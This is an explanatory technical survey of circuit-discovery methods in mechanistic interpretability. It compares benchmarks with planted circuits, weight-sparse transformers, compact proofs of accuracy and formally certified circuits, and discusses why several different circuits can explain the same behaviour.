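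The program that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x" has two variables. The variable *is_x* is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and *frac_prevs* is the average of *is_x* up to the current position. On "xacx", *is_x* is 1, 0, 0, 1 and *frac_prevs* is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr then does the following:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each node can take.
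3. It turns each node into an MLP or attention block from a library of hand-designed ones.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which nothing else may use.
6. It writes out the weights.

The resulting model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one for each variable. One MLP layer computes *is_x* and one attention head computes *frac_prevs*, so the builder knows where every step happens.

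However, compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. A search method could do well on compiled models and still fail on an ordinarily trained network.

### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained more realistic networks for *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For each, they assigned every step of the known algorithm to a component of the transformer. During training, they made interchange interventions on the algorithm and the transformer together, and adjusted the weights until the outputs agreed.

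That isn't enough, because components outside the planned circuit can still interfere. Suppose the algorithm is $3x + 2$, component A computes $3x + 2$, B computes $x$, C computes $-x$, and the network outputs their sum. With $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 4$ as the source, swapping A gives 14, which matches the algorithm. But swapping only B gives 8, when the output should have stayed at 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs.

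Even so, the planted circuit needn't be the only one that passes. Suppose the output copies A, except when A is exactly 0, when it copies a backup, D. A is never 0 in ordinary runs, so none of the training swaps would reveal D. But under zero ablation, which sets everything outside the proposed circuit to 0, D alone would pass as the circuit. The training also lets outside components contribute a constant, since swapping a constant changes nothing. When Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated the components outside the planted circuits, some outputs changed, although mean ablation didn't change them. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may be "not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

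### How well searches recover the planted answer

A search method ranks a model's edges by importance, and a planted circuit shows which edges should come first. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. On the 16 models, ACDC and EAP-IG did best and were statistically indistinguishable from each other, while plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that these models had very small gradients, perhaps because of the unusually strict training. Small gradients would put EAP at a disadvantage it might not have on other models.

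Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared search methods on a planted IOI circuit and on four ordinary language models. Nobody knows the right edges in the ordinary models, so there they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of their two scores is

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges and $f$ is its faithfulness. A score of 0 means that the circuits match the model at every size. If circuits with up to half of the edges all fail completely and only the full model works, connecting the measured points with straight lines gives $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. Random circuits in GPT-2 got exactly that.

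| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Direct patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
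| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Direct patching had the best score in GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Information flow routes, which keep an edge when the vectors at its two ends are similar, recovered the planted circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG but gave far less faithful circuits in GPT-2. So a method's high faithfulness in an ordinary model doesn't guarantee that it finds the right edges. But the planted circuit comes from a single small model, and Mueller and colleagues ran direct patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

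Five methods score within 0.01 of each other on GPT-2, but we can't tell from this whether they found the same circuit. The scores also measure only how well the methods locate a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks of this kind don't test whether anyone can explain what the parts do.

Gupta and colleagues regard their collection as an easy test that any good method should pass, since each model has a single algorithm. That's reasonable, but the results for direct patching and EAP suggest some caution about failures too, because a method may fail only because of how the circuit was planted. Successes are even harder to generalize to language models, which use shared components for thousands of tasks and weren't trained to keep the rest of the network quiet during each one.

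### Networks trained to be easier to read

Researchers can also let training determine the algorithm but make the network simpler. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

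They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss with everything else mean-ablated (held at its average activation). Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were sufficient. They also found that removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance, which is evidence against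 a complete backup elsewhere in the model.

A circuit for closing nested lists led to a more surprising prediction. It detects nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

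Sparse training didn't remove redundancy, however. In the list circuit, two successive attention layers write to the same place, and Gao and colleagues checked that the later layer's signal is nearly a copy of the earlier one's. To simplify the circuit, they removed the later signal and scaled up the earlier one to compensate, so the published circuit describes a slightly altered model. They also say their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing.

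Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to close a string with the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in compatible ways, but the dense model could still compute it differently.

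### Many circuits in a readable network

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then used the pruning method to search for a circuit that performs an absurd task. When the next word should be "he" or "she", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The method found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the method somewhat favours what the model actually does, but it can also assemble behaviour that the model doesn't have.

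Another test of uniqueness uses prompts such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori searched for a circuit 100 times on such prompts, changing only the random seed, and 77 circuits met the target. On new prompts where both people had the same gender, many of the 77 were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time. The circuits therefore follow different rules, which is stronger evidence of conflicting explanations than low overlap between their edges.

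Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He had replaced Gao's mean ablation with zero ablation because zero ablation gave smaller circuits. He now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needs about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights across all of the training text instead of pruning for one task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained this way, far more than in dense models. Such explanations would depend less on the choice of prompts, but they don't yet cover how the weights work together.

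### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover every input, so it can account for failures that a test on sampled prompts might miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to calculate, from the weights, a proved lower bound on the model's true accuracy.

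To prove how accurate a model is, Gross and colleagues assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose that, for some group of inputs, the explained part of the model gives the right answer a lead of at least 5, and the unexplained part can reduce that lead by at most 3. The model must then be right on the whole group, so there is no need to run it on each input. If three unexplained parts could each reduce the lead by 2, the worst case would be a reduction of 6 and the proof would fail, even if the three normally cancel out. They found that such errors add up quickly and are the main obstacle to short proofs.

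| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path weights | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9%, so the shorter proofs guarantee much less than the models achieve. But proving the 95.3% bound takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the bound depends on the explanation being roughly right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

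The proof certifies the model's accuracy but doesn't show that the explanation is the only one. Running every input gives the best bound without any explanation, and two explanations could both lead to valid bounds. If one gives a much tighter bound for the same amount of computation, that's a good reason to prefer it.

### Certifying a circuit over a region

Hadad and colleagues certify the circuit itself. Their first guarantee is that, for every input $z$ in a region $Z$,

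$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \leq \delta,$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output with the rest of the network held at fixed values, $f_G$ is the full network's output and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images, containing every image that differs from one of them by no more than a set amount. To check the guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. They then ask a verification program whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$. Their search removes a part only if the program can certify what is left.

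They used image classifiers, far smaller than a language model, from an annual competition for verification programs. The units were neurons for MNIST. For the other datasets, they were convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns.

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, ordinary and certified | Average time, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
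| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 units | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 units | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 units | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 units | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region, by construction. Most of the ordinary circuits, which the same search found by testing sampled inputs, fail somewhere very close to those inputs. Adding a few more units would have prevented these failures.

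This guarantee can't single out a circuit when the network is redundant. In the network that outputs 1 if either A or B is 1, {A} and {B} would each pass verification under zero ablation. Hadad and colleagues' stricter guarantee requires the circuit to keep the right output whatever values the other parts take from inputs in the region. {B} fails this requirement because A might be 1 when the output should be 0.

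More than one circuit can meet even the stricter guarantee. Suppose a network makes three copies of its input, which is 0 or 1, and outputs the value that most of the copies have. Any two copies form a circuit that passes, because together they give the right output for both inputs whatever the value of the third. No smaller circuit passes. When components work side by side, as these do, the guarantee rules out two circuits with no parts in common. If both passed, we could give one its values for an input of 0 and the other its values for an input of 1, and the output would have to be both 0 and 1. In a small neighbourhood where the right output barely changes, this contradiction disappears, and two separate circuits could both pass.

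### What stricter criteria can remove

Nobody can yet certify circuits in a large language model, so researchers have to narrow down the candidate circuits with better tests, each of which removes a different kind of ambiguity.

| Requirement | What it can rule out | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pass sufficiency, necessity, completeness and independence tests together | Circuits that omit an active pathway | Circuits that tie on all of them, as different wirings of circuit 34 did |
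| Match on more varied inputs | Circuits that match only on the original prompts | Redundant circuits that match on every input |
| Match the full output distribution | Circuits that give the right answer but distort other predictions | Different circuits with nearly the same distribution |
| Keep only edges that recur across searches | Edges that one search picked up by chance | Pathways that the search always misses |
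| Work whatever the outside parts do | Circuits that need the outside parts at convenient values | Overlapping circuits, such as the pairs of copies |

More varied inputs would have helped most in Drori's experiment, where a few prompts with two men or two women expose the wrong rule. Matching the full distribution made Edge Pruning's IOI circuits more alike, but it wouldn't have revealed that rule without different prompts.

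*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly effective. But the competition scored circuits on faithfulness, and an unstable edge can still be real. A search on "Apple shares fell" might return the context pathway in half of its runs and the capital-letter pathway in the other half. A rule that keeps only edges found in at least 80% of runs would discard both pathways. Researchers can guard against this by grouping similar circuits before looking for common edges within each group.

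A reply to Drori's post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of what lies outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of it. When everything outside is always removed, the search can select a circuit for which the effects of those removals happen to cancel. A circuit that has to work under many different removals can't depend on one such combination. The reply adds that the adversary needs limits, because otherwise it can break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

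None of these requirements determines which units or which ablation to use, and a stricter search doesn't always find a truer circuit. Drori noticed that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the model's final normalization magnifies the circuit's contribution. When he fixed the normalization at its original values to prevent this, the circuits became much larger. They did better on the same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.
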